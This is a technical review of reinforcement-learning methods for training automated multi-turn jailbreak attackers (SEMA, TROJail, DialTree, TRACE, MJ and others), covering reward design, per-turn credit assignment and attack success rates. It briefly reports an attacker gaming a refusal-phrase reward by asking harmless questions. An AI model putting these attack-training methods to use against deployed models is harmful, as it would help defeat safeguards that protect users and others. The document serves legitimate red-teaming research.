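Agreement multiplies the other two scores, so a reply unrelated to the request scores zero, however harmful or detailed it is. The table shows this effect with two invented replies that differ only in agreement. The last column gives the plain average of the three scores for comparison.

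| | Agreement | Risk | Detail | Reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Reply B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Reply A has drifted to a different harm. A plain average would still give it 72% of reply B's score, but the product gives it 22%.

The choice between the plain average and the product can change whether training makes a plan more or less likely. Suppose these two replies are in a group with two refusals that score 0, and all four plans are in the correct format, so the extra point does not affect the advantages. With the plain average, the group mean is 0.36 and reply A's plan has an advantage of +0.66, so GRPO makes the drifting plan more likely. With the product, the mean is 0.22 and the advantage is −0.20, so GRPO makes the same plan less likely. Reply B's plan has a positive advantage in both cases.

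A widely used scoring formula that accompanies StrongREJECT has a similar form. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives it as the average of a specificity score and a convincingness score, multiplied by 1 if the target complied and by 0 if it refused. The formula has no separate factor for agreement, so a specific, convincing reply about the wrong harm could score well. This problem matters more in long conversations, which have more turns in which to drift off topic.

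SEMA's reward can give credit to a harmless reply because it adds the scores for risk and detail. For example, a reply with an agreement of 0.9, a risk of 0 and a detail of 0.8 earns 0.36. Such partial scores may help early in training, when few plans succeed fully, but they also mean that a rising reward doesn't prove that jailbreaks are succeeding.

### What the attacker achieved

Feng and colleagues tested SEMA on AdvBench and on 159 HarmBench requests. They allowed one attempt per request and counted only the last reply. In the main experiment, they started the attacker from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it against that same model. They then tested it against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's smaller open-weight Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1-mini.

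Three judges scored the replies. The most lenient only checks whether the reply contains a typical refusal phrase. The HarmBench classifier is a model trained to decide whether the reply fulfils the request. The strictest, which the study calls the LLM classifier, is a language model that makes the same decision from written criteria. The table shows average success rates on AdvBench, calculated from the published results for each of the three targets.

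| Attack | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier | LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 98.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Crescendo | 90.3% | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| ActorAttack | 98.2% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| ADV-LLM (one message) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 46.2% |

SEMA's main result is an 80.1% attack success rate under the strictest judge. Feng and colleagues report that this is 33.9 points above the previous best, the single-turn attack ADV-LLM. Crescendo, the strongest earlier multi-turn method, scored about 40 points below SEMA.

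In AdvBench, 80% of the requests were also in the training data. Feng and colleagues found similar success rates on the remaining 20%, so the attacker does not seem to have memorised the training requests. On HarmBench, a harder test, SEMA averaged a 75.0% success rate under the HarmBench classifier, compared with 55.1% for ADV-LLM and 40.9% for Crescendo. Under the LLM classifier, SEMA averaged only 48.7% on the same requests.

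ActorAttack was almost never refused but rarely got what the original request asked for, which Feng and colleagues attribute to intent drift. This result fits poorly with their claim that reading the replies causes drift, because they had switched off the feature that lets ActorAttack revise its plan, so it ran without using the replies. Crescendo, which does read the replies, drifted much less.

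The results are also weak evidence on whether planning in advance beats adapting. Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo and most of the other interactive methods against GPT-4.1-mini, then replayed the attackers' messages against each test target. On the two open-weight targets, the messages were therefore responses to another model's replies, which removes much of the benefit of adapting. SEMA also did best on GPT-4.1-mini, where this handicap is smaller, but even there the replies during the replay could differ from the ones the messages were written for.

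SEMA had little or no lead in two HarmBench tests. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded on 70.6% of requests, compared with 69.2% for ADV-LLM, although ADV-LLM had the advantage of training on HarmBench and with a close relative of this target. Feng and colleagues also attacked the more resistant GPT-OSS-20B, using a version of SEMA built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AdvBench, this version scored 36.0% under the strictest judge and Crescendo scored 21.2%, but on HarmBench both scored 15.1%.

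### What made the difference

Feng and colleagues also built SFT and DPO variants from the same base model. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote whole plans, which the team played out and scored. The SFT variant then imitated the successful plans, and the DPO variant learned to prefer successful plans to failed ones.

| Training method | AdvBench, LLM classifier | HarmBench, HarmBench classifier |
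|---|---|---|
| SFT variant | 31.0% | 24.6% |
| DPO variant | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| SEMA | 80.1% | 75.0% |

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between MTSA and a GRPO attacker, since the base model is the same and all three methods learn from how the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning with GRPO scores about 50 points higher than the SFT and DPO variants. Feng and colleagues call SFT consistently stronger than DPO, but DPO has the higher average on HarmBench. The cause of the large gap is less clear, because GRPO draws fresh plans throughout training rather than once per round, and also learns from graded scores rather than only from success or failure. All three attackers plan in advance, so the gap does not show that an open-loop attacker learns better than a closed-loop one.

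The ablations used smaller models. To test the reward, Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against a Llama target of the same size and measured its average success rate on AdvBench across the three test targets. With the full reward, the attacker reached 67.5% under the LLM classifier. Without the agreement factor, it reached only 50.4% even though the targets refused less often, because it had partly learned to avoid refusals by asking for something other than the original request.

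When the team used the refusal-phrase check as the reward, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused, so the check counted every attempt as a success, while the LLM classifier counted none.

The reward does not seem to depend on a particular scoring model. A stronger scorer raised the average on AdvBench from 67.5% to 70.3% under the LLM classifier and left it almost unchanged on HarmBench (37.9% and 37.5%). Under the HarmBench classifier, the stronger scorer improved results by about 4 to 5 points on both sets.

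The first stage was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama attacker. Without that stage, the attacker kept refusing to write attacks and learned nothing from reinforcement learning, whereas with it the training reward rose steadily. This is the same problem as the four refusals, except that here the attacker refused. The experiment shows that the stage is necessary for a model that refuses to write attacks, but not how much it would help a model that is already willing.

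### The cost of a fixed plan

An open-loop attacker cannot react when the target refuses. If the third message gets a refusal, the attacker still sends the fourth as written, even if it builds on an answer the target never gave. The attacker also cannot exploit an unexpectedly helpful reply.

SEMA also cannot stop early. Feng and colleagues report that it often uses all its allowed turns, even though the target may have complied earlier. The extra messages waste time and can make the attack fail, since only the last reply counts. In their later work on SEMA-Auto, they say that such messages may push the target back towards refusal.

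*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy et al., 2025) describes DialTree, an attacker that limits the search while still using the target's replies. During training, it tries several messages at each turn, and each message starts its own branch of the conversation. To keep the number of branches down, the method discards any that are malformed or that a classifier judges off-topic, then randomly keeps a limited number of the rest. SEMA instead gives a low score to conversations that drift off-topic.

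In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted SEMA's reward for an attacker that reads every reply and is scored at every turn, rather than one that follows a fixed plan. They chose this closed-loop training because they consider its signal more realistic and want the attacker to learn how to respond to the target.

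## Reinforcement learning on the outcome of the whole conversation

SEMA's attacker learns from the target's last reply, but it has to write all its messages before the conversation starts. TROJail, which Xiong and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, also bases the reward on the last reply, but lets the attacker read each reply before writing its next message. DialTree and a hierarchical attacker by Belaire and colleagues, both from 2025, also train on complete conversations. They differ from TROJail in how the attacker explores and how they assign the reward to individual messages.

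### Why the ending should count

Scoring each message by the immediate reply gives almost no credit to an opening that only prepares for later messages. Xiong and colleagues therefore use an outcome reward, which depends only on how harmful the final reply is. If a harmless opening makes the last request succeed, training makes the attacker more likely to send every message in that conversation, including the opening.

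Their example is an ActorAttack conversation whose early messages scored low for harmfulness but steered the target towards the final answer. One example cannot show how common such conversations are, and the team did not test whether the last message would have worked on its own.

With an outcome reward, researchers also do not have to decide in advance what a good opening looks like. The reward depends only on whether the attacker achieves its goal, so the attacker can find openings that nobody had thought of.

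### What a single score leaves out

The drawback is a noisy signal. Suppose half of an attacker's conversations contain a useful second message, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%. The overall success rate is 30%. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a conversation with the useful message scores 0.7 above the average half the time and 0.3 below it the other half. The average difference is +0.2, so training makes the message more likely in the long run, but half of the updates from these conversations make it less likely. A message that makes no difference averages 0, but in any one conversation it is reinforced or discouraged as much as every other message.

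*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that search the web and use other tools. According to the paper, outcome rewards are reliable for short tasks but become sparse and erratic when a run lasts tens or hundreds of steps. A failed run may contain many useful steps, all of which get the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure. Jailbreak conversations of about five turns are much shorter, which may be why outcome rewards alone work fairly well for them.

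Rewards are scarcest early in training, when the attacker rarely succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues add auxiliary rewards to their closed-loop attacker for this reason.

### Multi-turn GRPO

Multi-turn GRPO applies the GRPO objective to whole conversations. For each harmful request, the attacker holds a group of $G$ conversations with the target. In TROJail, a conversation ends when a reply crosses the judge's threshold for success or when the attacker runs out of turns. The score of the last reply in conversation $i$ gives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ in the usual way. Training maximises

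$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{avg}_{i}\,\operatorname{avg}_{t}\ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)\big] - \beta D, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the attacker's message in turn $t$ of conversation $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the request plus everything both models have written so far. The rest works as in ordinary GRPO, except that the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ applies to a whole message instead of a single token.

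The ratio covers only the attacker's messages, so training does not teach the attacker to write the target's replies. But those replies are part of $s_{i,t}$, so the attacker learns which message to send after each reply.

The objective averages over the turns of each conversation, so each message in a two-turn success has a weight of one half, while each message in a five-turn failure has a weight of one fifth. Failed conversations always run to the turn limit, so a message in a quick success has more influence than a message in a failure.

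The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ has no turn index, so it is the same for every message in a conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* objects to this uniformity.

### TROJail's two process rewards

Xiong and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add two process rewards, which score the turns before the end. The first is meant to discourage messages that are too openly harmful. It is zero if a message triggers a refusal and otherwise equals the harmfulness score of the reply. The second is meant to prevent intent drift. It measures how close each reply is in meaning to the original request and gives more weight to later turns, so the attacker's reward is highest when the replies move closer to the request.

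The training program compares each turn's process reward with those of all other turns in the group. It then sums the results from that turn to the end of the conversation and adds a small fraction of the total to the outcome advantage. Two messages in the same conversation can therefore have different advantages, and an early message gets some credit for later replies.

Process rewards can also help when every conversation in a group fails. The final scores are then nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation mostly amplifies noise. The intermediate replies may still differ in how close they came to fulfilling the request, which gives the attacker something to learn from.

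Xiong and colleagues call the reward for immediate harm in HARM and other turn-level methods myopic, but they use a similar reward in TROJail. TROJail's special rule for refusals may change little, since a refusal would presumably score close to zero for harmfulness anyway. The criticism applies less to TROJail than to HARM because TROJail also passes credit back from later turns and gives most of the weight to the ending.

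### Two experiments on what makes a conversation succeed

Xiong and colleagues based the process rewards on two preliminary experiments. In the first, they inserted a message from another conversation at the start or in the middle of each of 50 multi-turn conversations, then replayed them against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the other messages unchanged. They had sorted the inserted messages into six levels by how harmful a reply each had originally drawn, with messages that had triggered refusals at the top. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average final score above that of the original conversations, but insertions beyond a certain level lowered it well below.

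This experiment was an intervention, so it supports the claim that a single message can change how a conversation ends. It is less clear which property of the message was responsible, because messages at different levels may also differ in topic or phrasing. The top level consists of messages that had already been refused, so its low scores may show that a refusal damages the rest of the conversation, whatever wording caused it. The experiment also kept the attacker's remaining messages fixed, so it does not show how well an adaptive attacker would recover, and it covered only one target.

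In the second experiment, which was observational, Xiong and colleagues compared successful and failed conversations that Siren had produced against four open-weight targets. The replies came steadily closer in meaning to the harmful request only in the successful conversations. The team considered this relevance a better guide to progress than harmfulness, which jumped only at the last turn.

Relevant replies might accompany success without causing it. A target that tends to comply will give relevant answers along the way and a harmful one at the end, while a target that keeps refusing will give neither. The late jump in harmfulness may also be partly an artefact of when the conversations stopped. If they ended at the first reply to cross the success threshold, as the team's general definition requires, no earlier reply in a successful conversation can have crossed it. Comparing attackers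 trained with and without each reward is a better test of whether the rewards help.

### How much the process rewards add

The main comparison reports ASR@3 on four open-weight targets and three test sets. Xiong and colleagues also trained one attacker on the outcome reward alone and another with process rewards that a separate model learned from the outcomes rather than from hand-written rules. The table shows each attacker's success rate averaged over the three test sets.

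| Target | Outcome reward only | Learned process rewards | TROJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.2% | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 65.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89.0% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Average | 81.4% | 83.7% | 86.2% |

TROJail leads X-Teaming, the best earlier method in the same comparison, by 13.2 points. Plain outcome-reward GRPO accounts for 8.4 of those points, and the process rewards account for the other 4.8.

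The gain from the process rewards also varies widely between models: 12.4 points on Gemma, 5.3 on Mistral, 1.4 on Llama and 0.2 on Qwen. Gemma was the hardest target for the outcome-only attacker, so its large gain fits the idea that process rewards help when successes are rare. But the gain is small on Llama, which was the next hardest.

The table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues trained their DialTree attacker five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its success rate averaged about 6 points across five commercial targets. If TROJail's results vary as much, only the gain on Gemma is clearly larger than the variation.

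Xiong and colleagues tested the two process rewards separately, but only on Gemma, where they help most. The outcome reward alone gave 65.4%. Adding only the reward for harmful replies raised this to 75.5%, adding only the relevance reward raised it to 70.4%, and adding both raised it to 77.8%. The reward for harmful replies, which resembles turn-level training, thus contributed more than the relevance reward, which was designed to track gradual progress.

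The HarmBench classifier supplied the reward in training and also judged the attacks in testing, so the attacker might have learned the classifier's quirks. To check this, the team had three other judges score the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TROJail had a higher success rate than X-Teaming, MTSA and ActorAttack under all three, ranging from 82.5% to 99.5%. Its lead over those methods is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of judge. The check did not include the outcome-only attacker, so it doesn't test whether the gain from the process rewards holds under other judges.

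TROJail's results depend heavily on which scorer provides the training reward. Its average against the same target fell from 80.6% with the default scorer to 68.5% with Llama Guard 3 and 36.0% with ShieldGemma, a small safety classifier from Google. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the other classifiers being smaller and weaker, but the default scorer also had an advantage because it was the test judge. They add that TROJail still beats Siren and MTSA with the weaker scorers, but their own figures contradict this for ShieldGemma, since Siren averaged 41.6% on that target and MTSA 58.3%.

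TROJail, which trains on fresh conversations, took only about a fifth longer to train than MTSA, and its attacks needed about half as many model queries.

### Separating strategy from wording

In August 2025, Belaire and colleagues published a method that addresses credit assignment by dividing the attacker into two policies. A high-level policy reads the harmful request and the conversation so far, then writes a short instruction on how to approach the next turn. A low-level policy turns this instruction into a message, one token at a time. In a conversation of five turns with 50 tokens each, a single policy would make 250 choices. The high-level policy makes only five, so it is easier to work out which of them mattered.

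The reward is not a pure end score. Each turn earns the harmfulness of the target's reply minus the harmfulness of the attacker's own message. The subtraction encourages the attacker to write messages that look innocent. The value of an instruction $g_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$Q(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(y_t) - h(x_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $h$ is the probability that a safety classifier assigns to "unsafe" and $V$ is the expected value of the rest of the conversation. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the fifth reply scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The opening instruction then has a value of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, although its own reply was harmless. Unlike GRPO, the method needs a separate network to estimate these values.

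The program assigns credit to the low-level policy token by token, by blanking out a token and measuring how far the message's score changes. It also blanks out pairs, since two words may carry the same meaning and blanking only one would change the score little. After each change, the program has the classifier score the original reply again instead of getting a new one from the target. A token's credit therefore reflects how the classifier reads the message, not how the target would have responded without that token. The classifier judges whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it answers the request, so the reward does little to prevent drift towards a different harm.

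The full system succeeded on 75.2% of HarmBench requests within five turns against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rate was 47.0% when the high-level policy was frozen during training and 40.7% when the low-level policy was frozen. A version with no high-level policy reached 31.2%, and an untrained version reached 2.1%.

Belaire and colleagues report the same 75.2% for a target that sees only the latest message, so the ablation apparently used that setting. When the target saw the whole conversation, as it would in an ordinary chat, the full system's rate dropped to 62.5%, which was still the best result, ahead of X-Teaming at 41.0%. In a separate test, the targets saw the full history and conversations could last up to 30 turns. The two-level attacker averaged 79.8% across two open-weight targets and three test sets, compared with 22.9% for the low-level policy alone.

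Training two levels clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. In the full system, only the high-level policy receives the harmful request, so removing that policy may have deprived the attacker of information as well as strategy.

### Branching from a shared history

Ordinary GRPO compares conversations sampled separately, which may differ from the first message onwards. DialTree, from October 2025, instead compares conversations from a tree, where several share the same beginning and split at a particular turn. Each path through the tree counts as one conversation and scores 1 if any reply crosses the threshold for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise.

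In an invented tree with two openings and two continuations of each, only one path succeeds:

| Opening | Second message | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| A | A2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | B1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | B2 | 0 | −0.58 |

Opening A belongs to two paths, so its total is +1.15, while opening B's is −1.15. Message A2 has a negative advantage even though it follows the better opening. The tree assigns different credit to different turns without a process reward. MTSA uses a similar comparison to build its preference pairs.

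DialTree's training also showed a side effect of shared credit. The attacker had learned through supervised fine-tuning to mark which part of its output is private reasoning and which part is the message, but it lost this ability during reinforcement learning. Nearly all conversations soon contained malformed output, and the reward collapsed. Most early conversations had failed, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the negative advantage penalised every token in them, including correct formatting. They solved the problem by exempting the formatting tokens from updates in conversations with a negative advantage.

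In the main test, DialTree had one attempt at each of 200 HarmBench requests, in a conversation of up to five turns. Its average success rate across 12 target models was 81.5%, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming. DialTree's rate was 82.7% on the six commercial models and 80.2% on the six open-weight ones, although its attacker had trained against only one small open-weight model. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o, the judge, gave any turn its highest harmfulness score. A different model had supplied the reward in training.

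Before the reinforcement learning stage, the same attacker averaged 37.0%, close to X-Teaming's result, so DialTree's lead comes from that stage. The ablations, which used a smaller training run, show which parts of it mattered. The table gives average success rates against Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 53.2% |
| Tree, no pruning | 51.2% |
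| Pruning, no tree | 66.3% |
| Tree, without removing malformed branches | 65.5% |
| Tree, without removing off-topic branches | 69.3% |
| Full DialTree | 76.2% |

Without pruning, the tree brought no improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues explain that an unpruned tree fills up with invalid and irrelevant conversations, which add noise to training. With pruning, the tree added almost 10 points. A wider comparison on ten targets gave a similar gain, from 68.8% to 77.3%. The exact size of this effect is somewhat uncertain because results vary between training runs, but the drop without pruning is too large for that variation to explain.

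Guo and colleagues also quadrupled the number of conversations in the group for each request, which raised the success rate against Mistral-7B from 71.5% to 86.5%. They credit broader exploration and richer feedback. A larger group is also less likely to consist entirely of failures, from which the attacker would learn nothing.

The success rate rose as Guo and colleagues extended the training conversations from one turn to five, then dipped slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end is too sparse for conversations that long, and suggest adding process rewards. They did not test this, and a dip that small could also be chance.

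## Giving each turn its own share of the credit

In DialTree, turns can receive different credit because of how the attacker explores. Two papers from 2026 try to work out each turn's share directly. *Not All Turns Matter*, which He, Wen and colleagues released in May, describes a method called TRACE (unrelated to the paper of that name on tool-using agents). Park and colleagues released MJ in July. Both methods keep multi-turn GRPO but replace the single advantage $\hat{A}_i$ with $\hat{A}_{i,t}$, which can differ between turns.

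### The case against a shared score

A score shared by all turns, like any pure outcome reward, rewards pointless messages in successful conversations and punishes useful ones in failed conversations. These errors average out only over many conversations, and each conversation takes time and requires queries to the target.

In mathematics or coding, a program can often check whether an intermediate step was right, but no such check exists for a message in a jailbreak. He, Wen and colleagues therefore estimate a turn's contribution by removing that turn from a finished conversation.

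### Removing one turn at a time

The leave-one-turn-out test has three steps.

1. Delete one turn before the last, including the target's reply, and leave a note that a round is missing.
2. Keep the attacker's final message unchanged and have the target answer it again.
3. Score the new reply and compare it with the original one.

The credit of turn $t$ is the drop in the judge's score,

$$c_t = \mathcal{J}(x_0, y_T) - \mathcal{J}(x_0, y'_T),$$

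where $y'_T$ is the new final reply. A large positive value suggests that the attack depended on the turn. A negative value means that the target's answer was more harmful without it.

| Original conversation | After removing the turn | Type of turn | Share of tested turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Fails | Critical | 47.1% |
| Succeeded | Still succeeds | Redundant | 52.9% |
| Failed | Still fails | Neutral | 94.1% |
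| Failed | Succeeds | Had held the attack back | 5.9% |

By this measure, a shared score rewards a redundant turn slightly more often than a critical one, leaving aside the final turn, which the test never removes. (The critical turns also serve as training examples for defending the target.)

In successful conversations, TRACE converts the credits into multipliers for the conversation's advantage:

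$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = m_t\,\hat{A}_i, \qquad m_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}.$$

Here $z_t$ is turn $t$'s credit minus the average credit in that conversation, divided by the standard deviation, with extreme values capped. The coefficient $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how unequal the multipliers can be. The final message always has a multiplier of 1, and the earlier ones average 1, so the rule moves credit between turns without changing the total.

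For example, a five-turn attack might succeed with a final score of 1. Removing turn 2 lowers the score to 0.1, and removing turn 1, 3 or 4 changes nothing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, turn 2 has a multiplier of about 2.04 and the other three have about 0.65 each. The redundant messages still become more likely, but much less so than turn 2.

When no single turn matters much, dividing by the standard deviation can let tiny differences in the judge's score decide which message gets most of the credit. If removing turn 2 had lowered the score by only 0.01, the multipliers would have been the same.

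### Blame for failed conversations

TRACE doesn't use the removal test on failed conversations, which He, Wen and colleagues say go wrong in several different ways. The test would also reveal little, because removing a turn from a failed conversation almost never changes the outcome.

The method compares each message with those at the same stage of successful conversations against the same target. It assigns more blame to a message that is unusually harmful or unusually harmless for its stage, or that strays too far from the original request. The target must be the same because models react differently. After an early refusal, for example, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still recover, while attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did. The method also applies a small, separate penalty to messages that trigger a refusal.

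This rule measures how closely a message resembles earlier successes rather than its effect, so it may discourage an unusual strategy more than a familiar one that failed for the same reason. The multipliers are also never negative, so a good opening in a failed conversation still becomes less likely, though by a smaller amount.

He, Wen and colleagues found that the attacker's messages in successful conversations did not move steadily closer in meaning to the request. They say this challenges the relevance reward in TROJail. But that reward applies to the target's replies, which can move closer to the request even if the attacker's messages do not.

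### What TRACE gained

He, Wen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter attacker against each of three open-weight targets. With one attempt of up to five turns, its success rate averaged 85.0% across the targets and three test sets, compared with 70.0% for TROJail, the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline. A version trained against two targets at once averaged 87.1%, about 17 percentage points above TROJail. The paper's headline gain of about 25% is this same lead in relative terms.

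The HarmBench classifier supplied both the training reward and these test results. The single-target version still led TROJail by 18 points when GPT-4o scored the attacks and by 10 points when Llama Guard 4 did.

The ablation adds the parts of TRACE one by one. Each figure is an average over the three test sets.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
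| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 80.2% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| With removal test for successes | 86.2% | 73.6% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| With blame rule for failures | 87.8% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| With refusal penalty (full TRACE) | 90.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% | 85.0% |

Turn-level credit for successes and failures added about 9 points to plain GRPO, and the removal test accounts for 5 of them. Plain GRPO did slightly better than TROJail here, but Xiong and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiments. Part of TRACE's lead over TROJail therefore probably comes from differences in setup.

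The published margins of error don't cover variation between training runs. If that variation is as large as it was for DialTree, where the standard deviation was about 6 points, any single step in the table could be due to chance. But the success rate rises at every step on all three targets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Adding the removal test also shortened the average attack from 2.77 to 2.65 turns, which He, Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker wasted fewer messages. Adding the blame rule as well raised the average to 3.18 turns, apparently because the attacker spent longer on preparation.

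### How far to trust the removal test

Like the single continuations in MTSA, one new reply is a noisy estimate. If a target samples its words at random and answers the final message harmfully 70% of the time, with or without turn 2 in the history, then turn 2 contributes nothing. But in a successful conversation, the test would still classify turn 2 as critical 30% of the time, whenever the new reply happened to be safe. Telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one with the usual statistical confidence takes about 90 replies for each version of the history.

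Shah (2026) handles this problem in *Causal Agent Replay* by replaying a step many times and reporting a confidence interval for its effect. Shah uses the method to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong, but the statistical problem is the same.

TRACE avoids most of this noise by having the target always choose the most probable next word during training. Asking it again with an unchanged history should then usually produce the same answer. (According to Shah, hosted models vary somewhat even at this setting, because of rounding and the way servers group requests.) The test still examines only the most likely reply, however. If the target is close to the boundary between complying and refusing, a trivial change in the history can flip that reply, and a target that samples its words may behave differently.

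The shortened history also never occurred. The attacker's last message may refer to an answer that is now missing, and the target may refuse because the message no longer makes sense. The removed turn would then look more important than its content was. But the test can also underestimate an early turn that worked through later ones, because the replies it helped bring about stay in the history. For example, a good second message may have led the target to give a useful third reply, which remains when the second turn is removed.

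Shah reruns everything after the chosen step, which captures these indirect effects. But rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also reruns the later, decisive step, so the early one appears to have an effect too. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome.

Removing turns one at a time also cannot separate their joint effects. Suppose a successful attack has two preparatory turns and would fail if either were removed.

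| How the two turns work | Credit from removing one | Fair share of the success |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| The attack needs both | 1 each | 0.5 each |

In the top row, removing one turn changes nothing because the other does the same job, so both look redundant and get zero credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same result in teams of cooperating models when one member duplicates another's work. In the bottom row, each turn gets full credit, so the credit for a single success adds up to 2.

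The last column shows each turn's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the turn adds over every possible order of adding the turns. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses it to divide credit among the utterances of a dialogue. With four earlier turns, an exact calculation requires scoring 16 versions of the history, whereas the removal test requires only 5, including the original. Shah reduces the computation by sampling some of the orders. In an artificial test where a failure required two particular steps to go wrong, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split.

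He, Wen and colleagues acknowledge the strong interactions between turns and the unnatural history. They call the test an approximation and cite the higher success rate as evidence that it is useful. This evidence is indirect, because they do not compare their multipliers with randomly assigned ones. TRACE's fixed total makes double counting less harmful, since two turns that both look fully responsible share the extra weight. The fixed total doesn't help turns that can replace each other, which get no more credit than turns that did nothing.

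### Immediate and future credit

MJ removes nothing from the conversation. Park and colleagues have a judge score every reply, and they compare each turn with the same turn in the other conversations of the group. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the score of turn $t$ in conversation $i$, and let $R_{i,t}$ be the sum of the scores from that turn to the end. The immediate and future credits are

$$I_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \text{mean}(r_t)}{\text{std}(r_t)}, \qquad F_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t+1} - \text{mean}(R_{t+1})}{\text{std}(R_{t+1})},$$

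with means and standard deviations taken over the group. The advantage is a weighted sum of the two,

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = w^I_t\, I_{i,t} + w^F_t\, F_{i,t}.$$

The last turn has only immediate credit. The static version of MJ uses fixed weights. The dynamic version normalises the summed score $R_{i,t}$ directly, which in effect gives more weight to whichever part varies more within the group.

The choice can matter. Suppose a group consists of two three-turn conversations without discounting. Conversation A has turn scores of 0, 0.2 and 1.0, and conversation B has 0.6, 0 and 0. The credits for the opening turn are:

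| Credit at turn 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (scores 0 and 0.6) | −1 | +1 |
| Future (remaining scores 1.2 and 0) | +1 | −1 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised sum (totals 1.2 and 0.6) | +1 | −1 |

With equal weights, the two credits cancel, so training neither reinforces nor discourages either opening. Normalising the sum instead favours A's opening, because A's later advantage of 1.2 outweighs B's early advantage of 0.6. The credits cancel exactly because the group has only two members, and two different numbers always normalise to −1 and +1. In larger groups, static weighting keeps more information about the size of the differences.

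The example also shows the error that Park and colleagues want to prevent. If A's final score were 0.3 instead of 1.0, its total would be 0.5, below B's 0.6. A method that gives every turn the conversation's total would then discourage all three of A's messages, even though A outscored B in both of the last two turns. B's later messages would get credit for a score earned before the attacker wrote them. MJ ignores scores from earlier turns, so it would still reward A's second and third messages.

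This argument applies only when earlier replies earn rewards. If only the last reply earns one, as in SEMA, the sum $R_{i,t}$ is the same at every turn, and dynamic MJ gives every message the same advantage. It would therefore reward a pointless detour before a successful ending, just as plain GRPO does. TRACE is designed to detect such detours, while MJ mainly stops turns from receiving credit for what happened before them.

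### Where MJ's lead comes from

The dynamic version averaged an ASR@3 of 98.26% and the static version 97.88%, compared with 86.58% for SEMA and 86.23% for TROJail. These averages cover four open-weight targets and three test sets. Conversations had up to five turns, and a success at any turn counted. Because both versions did so well, Park and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to turn-level credit rather than to a particular weighting.

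Their ablations support this only in part. When they removed future credit from the static version, its success rate on the training target fell from 97.3% to 90.6%. On four other targets, it fell from 78.9% to 73.1% on average, although it rose on GPT-OSS-20B. This ablation is better evidence against short-sighted training than the comparison of MTSA with GRPO, because it changed only the credit rule and kept the attacker model and general setup the same.

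Park and colleagues also trained an attacker by giving every turn the last reply's score. The table shows averages over the four targets in the main comparison.

| Credit rule | Three attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic MJ | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| Static MJ | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Last reply's score for all turns | 95.9% | 84.2% |

The rules are nearly tied with three attempts, which can make up for a less reliable attacker. Scores for the two MJ versions shift by 1 to 2 points between the results behind this table and the main results, so the small gaps in the middle column mean little. With one attempt, MJ leads by 3 to 4 points. Most of that lead comes from Gemma-2-9B, where dynamic MJ reached 81.7% and the shared score reached 67.6%. The difference was less than a point on Qwen2.5-7B, and the shared score did slightly better on Mistral-7B.

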